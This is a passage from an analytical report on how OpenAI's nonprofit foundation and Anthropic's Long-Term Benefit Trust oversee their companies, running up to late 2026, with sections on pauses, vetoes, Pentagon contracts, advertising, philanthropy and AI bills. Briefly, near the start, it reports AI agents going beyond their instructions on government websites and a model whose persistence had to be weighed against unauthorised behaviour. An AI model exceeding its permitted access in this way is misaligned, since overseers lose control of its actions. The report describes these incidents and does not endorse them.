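| 7 August | Development of its Astra model, and internal work below a new security standard | OpenAI's own safety framework required it |
| 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | OpenAI wanted time to strengthen its safeguards |
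| Late September | Training of its most advanced models | Agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short of OpenAI's safety standard |

The August pause applied to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. In the late-September case, OpenAI promised to resume only when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It resumed in October with tighter security and no internet access for frontier training (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

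The public evidence suggests that management made the decision in all four cases. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the first decision followed from a written policy. OpenAI's statement about the second, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), uses "we" throughout and mentions neither the SSC nor the Foundation.

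OpenAI's rules are also supposed to work this way. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the SSC oversees those decisions. Stokel-Walker explains that Altman or someone designated in his place decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The SSC can step in, but a model can be released without it doing so.

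The pauses went against OpenAI's immediate commercial interest. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards, and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. This is evidence that managers were willing to accept these burdens, but not that the nonprofit made them do so.

The SSC may have pressed for the pauses in private, but they can be explained without it. Anthropic has no committee that can directly halt a release, and it also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents in July, as Nolan (2026) reported. OpenAI also had to consider its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The head of safety systems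 and several other senior people in safety and ethics had already left. Employees forced the board to take Altman back in 2023, but in 2026 their departures may have pushed the company toward caution.

The GPT-6.1 delay is the closest of the four to the SSC's main job, because it concerned a finished model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns about the model, and that the company's new head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". She said it had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Because the managers delayed the release themselves, the committee did not have to choose between using its veto and letting the model be released.

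### The trust's record at Anthropic

The LTBT's trustees act mainly by choosing directors, so outsiders can judge them mostly by their appointments. In October 2026 loops counted three sitting directors appointed by the trust: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, whose appointment loops attributed to the trust by process of elimination. Jay Kreps held the fourth seat for two years before resigning in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest.

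These directors know how to run large organisations, but none is known for work on AI safety, which fits Mowshowitz's view that the trust is built for good governance in general. If the trustees had wanted directors who would regularly challenge the company's researchers on technical risks, they would probably have chosen different people.

The trustees still hadn't filled Kreps's seat on 7 October, although in those months Anthropic disclosed its own security incidents, paused some training and prepared for its stock market listing. Finding a director who is qualified, free of conflicts and willing to join a company about to go public can easily take half a year. But trustees who expected to need their majority soon would have had a strong reason to hurry.

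Nothing public shows the trustees, or the directors they chose, blocking a release, a contract or an investment. Kevin Frazier, the law professor who called the trust a gamble on its members' character, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate for the board to make the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Board votes are private, so the trust's directors may have changed the company's plans without outsiders knowing, or they may have agreed with every plan they saw.

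### Why a veto may leave no trace

An unused power to overrule the business can be worthless, or it can be so effective that nobody provokes its use. A hypothetical case shows how hard it is to tell which is true. Suppose a manager who cares only about profit has a model that needs another month of testing, which would cost $2 billion. The manager can do the testing first or submit the model to a safety committee immediately. If the committee approves the untested model, the company saves the $2 billion. If the committee blocks it, the company still has to do the testing and loses another $1 billion on a cancelled launch.

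Let *q* be the chance that the committee blocks an unready model. Submitting early is worth 2(1 − *q*) − *q*, or 2 − 3*q*, billion dollars more than testing first. The manager therefore submits early if *q* is below 2/3 and tests first if *q* is above it. The average results over twelve such models are as follows.

| Chance of a block (q) | What the manager does | Models blocked | Unready models released |
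| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Submits early | 0 | 12 |
| 1/4 | Submits early | 3 | 9 |
| 1/2 | Submits early | 6 | 6 |
| 3/4 | Tests first | 0 | 0 |

The number of vetoes is a poor measure of a committee's strength. A committee that never objects issues none, but neither does one that would object nearly every time, because the company doesn't submit proposals it expects to be vetoed. Only committees between these extremes leave a record of vetoes. A short list therefore doesn't prove a critic's claim that the committee is weak or a company's claim that it has behaved well.

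Real managers misjudge both their models and their overseers, so even a strict committee should have to object occasionally. Kolter's two formal requests would fit a strict committee whose managers occasionally misjudge it, but they would also fit a fairly lenient one. The last column, which covers releases that should have been stopped, distinguishes the two.

The Hugging Face breach shows that fear of the SSC, if there was any, did not make OpenAI's staff cautious enough when testing models internally. But the staff were not about to submit anything to the committee, and people are deterred only when they expect somebody to check their decisions. Managers could have been careless about research and still very careful about releases, where they expected a review.

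Deterrence also requires overseers who can notice a problem. In the example, the committee can tell when a model is unready. If it can't, *q* is low however strict its members are, and managers will know this. The nonprofit's staffing is therefore better evidence of deterrence than the number of times it has overruled the business.

### What the Foundation has to work with

The OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalisation. That month OpenAI announced that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in curing diseases, AI resilience, jobs and community programmes. The Foundation has found well-qualified people for this work, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba to lead the resilience programme. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone was employed to help the nonprofit oversee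 the company. The Foundation had no chief executive in September.

A lack of money can't explain why the committee has no announced staff. Twenty specialists at a hypothetical $1 million a year each would cost $20 million, or 2% of what the Foundation plans to give away, and under the agreement with California the company has to provide reasonably necessary staff for free. So either the committee has not asked for staff, the company has refused, or the committee has staff that OpenAI has not announced. The first would be the most worrying, because it would mean the directors thought they could manage without staff.

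Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave some support to that reading at the trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". Taylor was right that the nonprofit doesn't need to do its own research, but he did not mention in his answer that the attorneys general left the company in charge of safety on the condition that the nonprofit would check its work.

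The boards have changed little. On 21 July, the day it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced two new directors, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY. Each joined both boards, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Customers are not investors, and an unreliable model would harm a bank as much as anyone, but these directors still have more reason than most people to want new models soon.

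Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September was a more significant change. While working at OpenAI, he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He left in 2021 to found a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems will stay under human control. He joined the Foundation's board and the SSC, but not the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, but stressed that the numbers were rough. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

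*OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum, because the agreement with California required a second nonprofit-only director by late October and only two of the eleven directors are now nonprofit-only. The count is correct, but the criticism is a little unfair. OpenAI could have met the requirement with someone who had no expertise in AI safety. It chose a safety researcher who publicly doubted that the company was on track on the day it announced his appointment. Two votes in eleven won't decide what the Foundation's board does, but one expert who can recognise a weak safety argument may have a lot of influence on a small committee that needs technical judgement, and managers will have to prepare for his questions.

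But Christiano can only ask about what he hears of, and much of that comes from employees. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety and alignment. They then appealed to the SSC and two other bodies in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face incident, which the SSC was supposed to oversee. All three wrote that their sudden dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts. They denied leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs allowed.

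The letter gives only their side, and companies sometimes have good reasons for a dismissal but can't discuss them. But the committee has an interest in the answer whoever is right. If safety staff believe they could be dismissed for speaking up, the SSC will hear about problems late or not at all.

### What the attorneys general have followed up

The agreements with California and Delaware give officials more access than the public has, including regular meetings with the people in charge. Nobody outside knows what happens in those meetings. California's attorney general began investigating the Hugging Face incident, which became public in early September. *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the restructuring, lists the investigation but gives no result. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission served legal demands on OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents,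 safeguards and privacy.

An investigation could resolve a lot, because the attorney general can ask to see the committee's papers. But the findings may not become public. If the investigation ends in a private settlement, outsiders may learn what OpenAI agreed to change but not what the SSC knew in June.

Not For Private Gain has compared OpenAI's conduct with each of its commitments. It rates OpenAI compliant on the SSC's power to halt a release, based on Kolter's testimony, and potentially noncompliant on three others: the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, the duty to give the nonprofit the resources it needs, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. The missing staff are decent evidence for the resources rating. The independence rating depends on whether directors with commercial ties to OpenAI count as independent, which the agreements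 let the company's own board decide. The mission-only rating is harder to justify from the incident alone. People who cared only about the mission could still have misread the alert of 27 June, so a bad outcome doesn't show that anybody put shareholders first.

OpenAI's account doesn't really contradict the coalition's, because it covers what the company has told the committee since July, and the coalition mostly asks what the company told it before then. The answer would most naturally appear in the annual public report on progress towards the mission, which the same agreements require OpenAI to publish. The first report was due around the restructuring's anniversary on 28 October 2026. OpenAI had not published one when the coalition checked in September.

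### The records that would settle it

A dated list of the SSC's interventions would be more useful than any general description of its role. The list would need to include what the managers proposed, what the committee asked for, how long each delay lasted and whether the managers objected. A two-month delay to a major model over the managers' protests would be strong evidence that the nonprofit can overrule the business, while a two-day delay to finish some paperwork would be almost no evidence. The list would also show whether the committee asked for the August and September pauses before the managers announced them.

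The most revealing fact about the Hugging Face incident is when the committee first heard about the warnings. If it heard in June and was content to let the tests continue, it misjudged the information it had. If it heard only after the breach, the company had no working way to tell its overseers about a serious problem.

Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish the contract language that defines "safety and security", the board resolution that sets out the authority of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and figures for the committee's staff and budget. It also asks whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The answer would help show how far the committee's authority extends, because a military contract can change what a model is used for more than any new release does. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has a say in such contracts.

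Some of this would be sensitive. A description of the flaw that delayed a model might help someone exploit it, and a company can reasonably keep a product's schedule from its competitors. Neither reason applies for long, so OpenAI could publish each decision a year late. Alternatively, it could show everything to the attorneys general immediately and publish only the dates and outcomes.

Anthropic would need to disclose less, because its trust has fewer occasions to act. It could publish how often the trustees meet, which company plans they were notified of, and whether they have ever advised against one. It could also state whether the directors the trustees elected have ever voted together against the founders and, if so, which side won.

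## Whether these labs give up money that ordinary companies would take

When OpenAI or Anthropic gives up money, the choice is evidence of a mission only if a company that cared only about profit would have chosen differently. Every company turns down money sometimes. A carmaker recalls a faulty car because the lawsuits would cost more than the recall, and a bank drops a client who might embarrass it.

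Suppose a lab turns down a contract that would have earned it $200 million. If the refusal is worth $150 million in new customers, better recruits and avoided lawsuits, the lab has sacrificed $50 million. If it is worth $250 million, a company that cared only about profit would have refused too. Outsiders can often see what a lab gave up, but they have to guess what it gained. Cases are therefore most informative when the loss was very large, or when rivals faced the same choice and took the money.

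Even when a lab does give up money, that doesn't show its governance was the cause, because a chief executive with strong convictions could make the same decision at a company with no trust or foundation. A lab with nothing to spare after satisfying its investors can hardly give up money at all.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic had supplied Claude to the US military since 2024, on terms that banned its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court's account of the dispute.

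President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic had already said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two uses.

The contract, which the Pentagon awarded in 2025, was worth at most $200 million, or under four days of Anthropic's revenue at the annual rate of nearly $20 billion that Lightsource gave in March. The designation put far more revenue at risk. Hegseth had implied that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic, and defence contractors began dropping Claude. Amodei (2026) later wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the official letter covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with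 the department, which left most customers unaffected. But Anthropic did not know this when it refused. Even a one-in-ten chance of losing a quarter of its sales would have meant an expected loss of $500 million a year, more than twice the contract's maximum value.

It is hard to tell what Anthropic has lost. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon had moved two-thirds of its AI workflows off Claude. Nolan reported that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and of customers who delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. But the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter, and its very fast growth hid any lost sales.

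Anthropic also benefited from the refusal. Claude reached the top of Apple's American chart of free apps within days, and many AI researchers, including some at rival labs, publicly supported the company. Anthropic had another commercial reason to refuse. Amodei had argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and no supplier wants its product to kill the wrong people. That reason does not apply to surveillance, where the danger comes from the product working as intended.

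The best evidence that Anthropic's refusal was a sacrifice is that competitors took the business. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI said its contract ruled out much the same uses as Anthropic's, but it accepted the "all lawful purposes" language that Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI's position was a little different, because a supplier gains more from accepting terms that a rival has just refused.

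Google, an ordinary company, also gave up military work in 2018, when it let a contract for analysing drone footage lapse after thousands of its employees protested. But Google kept its other government business, whereas Anthropic refused under an explicit threat and held its position for months after the government carried out the threat. A company that cared only about profit would probably have signed in February and relied on its lawyers to argue about what "lawful" meant.

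The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders give some weight to the mission. It is much weaker evidence that the Long-Term Benefit Trust works, because nothing public suggests that the trustees took part in the decision. OpenAI took the contract even though a foundation appoints its directors. Anthropic's structure may still have helped, since investors who disliked the fight could not easily replace the leaders conducting it.

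Courts have issued conflicting rulings because the government used two different laws. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the designation made under the narrower law. Nolan reports that the court found the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 procurement security law. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law covers any supplier able to manipulate how its product works, whatever its motive. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law to cover sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing limits that the government disliked.

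Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands until the court agrees to rehear the case.

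The courts also disagree about the reason for Anthropic's loss. The California court saw it as punishment for the company's speech. The Washington majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and that the company's support for AI regulation played no part. If the majority is right, Anthropic could have avoided the whole loss by signing, so its refusal is a clearer example of a lab choosing to give up money.

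### Models held back

Ordinary companies also hold back models, so a lab's decision to do so doesn't by itself show that it is putting its mission ahead of money. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, but didn't release it. It later said it had not wanted to speed up an AI race. Google had a capable chatbot called LaMDA at the same time and didn't release it either. Its executives told staff that a large company had more reputation to lose than a startup if a chatbot made things up. Anthropic probably gave up more relative to its size, because it had no search business to protect and being first would have made it famous.

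In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was "too good at hacking into software", according to Fortune as quoted by the blog anintent. Anthropic gave selected companies access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. A company seeking only profit might well have done the same, because if criminals had used the model to shut down a hospital network, the lawsuits and political reaction could have cost more than a few months of sales. The restricted programme also introduced the model to some of the world's largest software buyers.

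Later that spring Anthropic took two more models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. Fortune reported that the Commerce Department had ordered it to, so the shutdown is not evidence of whether the company is willing to give up money for safety.

The delays requested by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are also hard to use as evidence, because nobody outside the company knows how much they cost. OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 were clearly expensive, but they followed a security breach that had brought in a state investigator, and an ordinary company that feared liability would also have slowed down.

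Everyday refusals may be a better test than dramatic ones of whether a lab will give up money. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told the Associated Press that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models used to answer almost any question and have become much more circumspect. She wondered whether the labs would relax those limits as they lose customers to open Chinese models that answer whatever people ask. If a lab kept a restriction for years while losing identifiable customers over it, outsiders could roughly estimate the revenue it gave up.

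### Safety policies that became narrower

Each lab has written down when it would hold back a dangerous model. A lab gives up no money under such a promise until a model reaches the threshold, so what it does at that point shows whether it is willing to.

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026, in the same week as Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic replaced this with a weaker promise to delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new policy also required regular public reports on risk and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said that stopping while competitors carried on would not help anyone.

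The race model gives Kaplan's argument some support, but Anthropic already knew about its competitors in 2023. A promise to stop regardless of rivals was valuable mainly because it would hold when stopping was expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it as that moment approached. A company worried about its funding would have done this, and so would a sincere one that had changed its mind about tactics. That autumn, Anthropic postponed its next training run without an outside order, which suggests at least some sincerity.

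OpenAI now has two safety policies. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, is the more demanding. In May 2026 it added a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, and with the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain compared the two policies.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model with a critical capability | Stop further development | No such commitment |
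| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Judging risks and safeguards | Assigned to the Safety Advisory Group | Not assigned to that group |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |
| Breaking the policy | No penalty under SB 53 | Penalties under SB 53 |

The promises that would cost OpenAI the most are therefore in the document that is not enforceable under SB 53. Most corporate lawyers would recommend this arrangement. OpenAI probably wanted to avoid giving regulators and plaintiffs a document to use against it. Fines can't be the main concern, because SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, which OpenAI takes in about every thirteen minutes. OpenAI may still follow its stricter policy, as it did in August when it held back work on its Astra model.

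The stricter policy was supposed to specify safeguards for models with critical capabilities before OpenAI built one. OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level in hacking, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August without having published the policy update. Not For Private Gain concludes that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards when it needed them.

OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. Google, an ordinary corporation, has written that its safety protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic's change in February brought it closer to both. The mission-governed labs and the ordinary company now take roughly the same position on whether to stop when rivals don't, which is the most important question in a race.

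### Mission wording and advertising

For several years OpenAI's tax filings described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 shortened this to ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI Report Card* faults the company for dropping "safely" and links the change to the closure of four safety teams over about two years. *Not For Private Gain* is also critical of OpenAI, but rates it compliant on its mission because the wording has not changed since the restructuring.

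Both are correct about the wording. The shorter version follows OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which also left "safely" out of the mission statement and addressed safety separately. In any case, changing the wording neither earns nor costs money. The other deleted phrase is more interesting, because OpenAI had been raising money from profit-seeking investors since 2019, which made the old text hard to defend.

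What happened to the safety teams is better evidence, because staff and computing cost money. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, a fifth of the computing it had secured by then. Press reports in 2024 said the team never received anything close to that, and OpenAI dissolved it the same year. The reported shortfall is stronger evidence than the dissolution, because OpenAI had promised a specific amount, while a company can move safety researchers to other teams without doing less safety work.

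The two labs are easier to compare on advertising. Altman called it a last resort in 2024, but in February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for Americans using the free and cheapest paid versions. It said the advertisements would not influence the answers. OpenAI had large losses to cover and hundreds of millions of users who paid nothing, so an ordinary company would have done the same. Anthropic promised to keep advertisements out of Claude and promoted that promise on television during the Super Bowl.

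Anthropic's promise not to show advertisements probably cost it little revenue, because it had so few free users. Lightsource reports that over 80% of Anthropic's business came from enterprise customers in January, and companies don't want advertisements in the software their staff use for work. The promise also gave Anthropic a selling point. In the same winter, Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, said it had no plans to put advertisements in its Gemini app.

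### Google, Meta and xAI

Lévesque concluded in a study for the AI Now Institute that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all put financial interest first in the end. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms, and removed that promise in February 2025. The Pentagon dispute is the clearest exception to Lévesque's conclusion.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has independent experts grade the companies in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and Meta and xAI received grades in the D range. No company scored higher than a D on its plans for controlling AI that could threaten human survival.

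These grades only loosely fit the theory that mission-governed labs are more careful. Google and Meta are both ordinary listed companies whose founders or founders' families hold voting control, yet the gap between them is larger than the gap between Google and the two labs. So something other than legal form, perhaps the beliefs of the people in charge or the kind of customer they serve, explains much of the difference. Labs also earn points on the index for publishing policies and test results, which costs far less than giving up a contract.

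xAI often appears as proof that a public benefit corporation can behave like any other company. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls the legal form "ethics-washing" and cites xAI's polluting data centre in Memphis and its chatbot's praise of Hitler. But CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up its benefit status in May 2024, before either episode. The example therefore says little about how benefit corporations behave. It does show how easily a company without an outside body to object can drop the status.

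### Sharing the gains

A lab can compete as hard as any other company and still give away much of the proceeds. In the simple model, it maximises profit first, then spends part of it on the mission. That may satisfy people who mainly fear that AI will make a few people extremely rich, but it won't satisfy those who fear an accident, because a later grant can't undo a reckless release.

The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion stake in OpenAI made it the richest charity in America at the end of 2025. It gave about $41 million to over 200 organisations that year, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on its tax filing. That is about 25 cents for every $1,000 it owned, though the comparison is a little unfair because it had held the stock for only two months by then. In the eight months to December 2026, it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred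 million.

Not For Private Gain still describes this pace of spending as slow. American law requires a private foundation to spend about 5% of its assets a year. The OpenAI Foundation is not subject to that rule, but 5% of its assets would be more than $8 billion. When the restructuring closed, OpenAI announced a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience, which would take 25 years to spend at $1 billion a year. That pace is odd for an organisation whose leaders expect AI to transform society very soon. Spending faster would be difficult, though, because nearly all the Foundation's wealth is stock in one unlisted company, and selling much of it would also reduce the Foundation's stake.

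The coalition also worries about grants that save the company money. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute company money. If OpenAI would otherwise have paid its own share, the grant transferred charitable money to its shareholders.

Anthropic had no comparable endowment until 18 October 2026, when it announced a Public Benefit Fund holding 5% of its shares. The fund received about 847 million shares, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compared the announcement with the prospectus. They were worth about $70 billion at the offering price of $83. The board may add up to 2% each time the share price rises by half and stays there. For the first addition, the price would have to be above $124.50 on at least 90 of 120 trading days.

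So far, however, Anthropic has given up very little through the fund. The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary, and Anthropic's board decides what it pays out until the board approves another arrangement. A company that moves shares into its own subsidiary can still change its mind. Shareholders bear the cost only when the shares, or the proceeds from selling them, leave the group, and that cost could be very large. Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it chose this form so it could move between different kinds of giving, and that it won't use the fund's equity for lobbying or political donations.

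Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, described the pledge alongside a coming stock market listing and growing public hostility to AI, which suggests a motive that any company might have. Ordinary companies also make such gifts. When Google listed in 2004, it promised about 1% of its equity and profits to good causes, though it ran its charitable arm as a business to keep more flexibility. Anthropic's 5% is harder to explain as publicity, because a much smaller pledge would have drawn similar coverage. How much money Anthropic gives up will depend on the payments it makes.

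The company adds that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good once the fund is combined with older pledges. The older pledges are the founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth and a programme in which Anthropic matches shares that employees pledge to charity. About half the staff take part in the programme. It is the easiest of these commitments to count as a cost to investors, because it was a $541 million expense in 2025, about 4% of operating expenses. But it also helps Anthropic recruit people who want to give, so part of that money is pay. The founders' pledge costs other shareholders nothing because it comes from the founders' own wealth.

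### What nonprofit hospitals did when the incentives changed

Economists have studied nonprofit hospitals for decades because they work alongside for-profit ones and treat similar patients. Mark Duggan (2000) used a policy change in California that came close to a natural experiment. Before 1990, the state's insurance for the poor paid hospitals little, so private hospitals left many of these patients to public ones. The state then began making large extra payments to hospitals where more than a quarter of patients were low-income. If nonprofit hospitals cared more about the poor than for-profit ones did, they should have been treating them already and changed less when the payments began.

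Nonprofit hospitals changed just as much as for-profit ones. Both took in more of the poor patients who had become profitable, mostly from public hospitals, and left the unprofitable ones there. The nonprofits put most of the extra revenue into financial assets instead of better care. Public hospitals hardly responded, because local governments cut their subsidies when the new money came in. Duggan found no sign that the spending improved poor patients' health.

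Later work found modest differences between types of hospital. Jill Horwitz (2005) found that among American hospitals, for-profits were the most likely to offer profitable services such as heart surgery, government hospitals were the most likely to offer unprofitable ones such as emergency psychiatric care, and nonprofits fell in between. For-profits were also quicker to start offering home health care when the government paid generously for it, and quicker to drop it when those payments ended. Horwitz and Nichols later found that nonprofits behave more like for-profits where they have more for-profit neighbours.

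Adelino, Lewellen and Sundaram (2015) studied how nonprofit hospitals respond when their financial investments gain or lose value, which changes how much money they have but not what patients need. Hospitals raised or cut capital spending by 10 to 28 cents for each dollar gained or lost, much as shareholder-owned companies do, so they were not protecting their plans from financial shocks. Executive pay and perks did not change noticeably, so managers were not taking the gains for themselves.

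The finding about neighbours is the most relevant to AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Google, Meta and xAI for customers and engineers, so they resemble a nonprofit hospital in a town full of for-profit ones. Unlike Duggan's nonprofits, they also have shareholders, which should make them more responsive to money. But Anthropic's founders still run the company and chose its mission themselves, whereas a hospital's managers may have inherited theirs. The Pentagon refusal looks more like a founder's decision than an institution's, and hospital studies are a poor guide to how founders behave.

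### Companies that foundations own

Many of Denmark's largest companies are a closer parallel to OpenAI, because charitable foundations control them while outside investors hold shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of the shares and about 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. OpenAI's Foundation had a similar equity stake after the recapitalisation.

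Steen Thomsen and colleagues (2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations kept their managers longer, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. Some of the difference arises because founders tend to leave companies that are already doing well to foundations, but the pattern also fits an owner that can't easily sell and doesn't need quick profits. OpenAI hasn't shown the same patience about returns. It has raised money as fast as it could because it can't yet finance itself from its sales, as an established company can.

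Novo Nordisk shows that a foundation can share its gains without changing how its company sells. The company's drug Wegovy had an American list price of about $1,350 a month when Eli Lilly, an ordinary corporation, launched a competing drug in 2023 at about $1,060. Meanwhile, the Novo Nordisk Foundation became one of the world's largest funders of medical research. Its grants have been roughly 1% of its assets a year. For a charity whose wealth is tied up in one company, the OpenAI Foundation's slow start is therefore less unusual than the 5% rule suggests.

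The Danish foundation has also used its power over the board. Novo Nordisk's share price fell steeply as Lilly took its customers, and in October 2025 the foundation pushed for a new board. The chair and six other independent directors left, and the foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as chair. He wanted the company to respond faster to its market. A foundation that can replace directors may therefore do so to protect the value of its stake, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake makes up nearly all of its assets.

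Hansmann and Thomsen found that Danish foundation-owned companies perform better financially when there is more distance between the foundation and the business, for example when fewer people sit on both boards. Directors who sit on both seem to find it hard to judge their own earlier decisions. OpenAI's nonprofit and company boards overlap almost completely, so the finding is a reason for concern, even though it is about profit rather than safety. The Danish companies provide little evidence about safety, because regulators, not foundations, decide whether a new drug is ready for sale.

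## Who gains from the laws these labs have supported and opposed

A lab risks little by asking for regulation in general terms. Its position on a specific bill is more informative, because a bill sets penalties, defines which companies it covers and may restrict the lab's own models. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken opposite sides on several such bills since 2024.

### What each view predicts

A lab that lobbies to protect itself would likely support rules that burden small or open-weight rivals more than itself, and oppose rules that restrict its models or expose it to large penalties. If it lobbied for its mission instead, it would likely support binding rules even when they cost it money, and object when legislators weakened them.

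| Kind of rule | Self-protection predicts | The mission predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed costs that also fall on small companies | Support | Support only if the gain in safety is worth it |
| Disclosure that the lab already practises | Support | Support |
| Large penalties, or power to block the lab's own models | Opposition | Support |
| Federal law that replaces stricter state laws | Support | Opposition, unless the federal law is at least as strict |

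Support for disclosure rules is therefore weak evidence of a lab's motives, weaker than its positions on penalties and on *pre-emption*, which is when federal law overrides state law.

Stigler's theory of capture explains why a company might want rules, but most companies would prefer fewer of them. A lab that opposes every strict bill is also protecting itself, even if it never tries to raise its rivals' costs.

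These are the main laws and bills on which the labs' positions are known:

| Law or bill | Whom it binds | Main duties | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, strictest rules for general-purpose models | Developers of models that took over 10²⁵ calculations to train, whatever the company's size | Test for serious risks and reduce them, report incidents, secure the model | Duties began in August 2025 |
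| California SB 1047 | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million to train, and of some costly modified versions | Safety plan, yearly outside audit, ability to shut the model down, no release at an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Governor signed it in September 2025 |
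| New York RAISE Act, as signed | Much the same companies as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Governor signed it in December 2025 |
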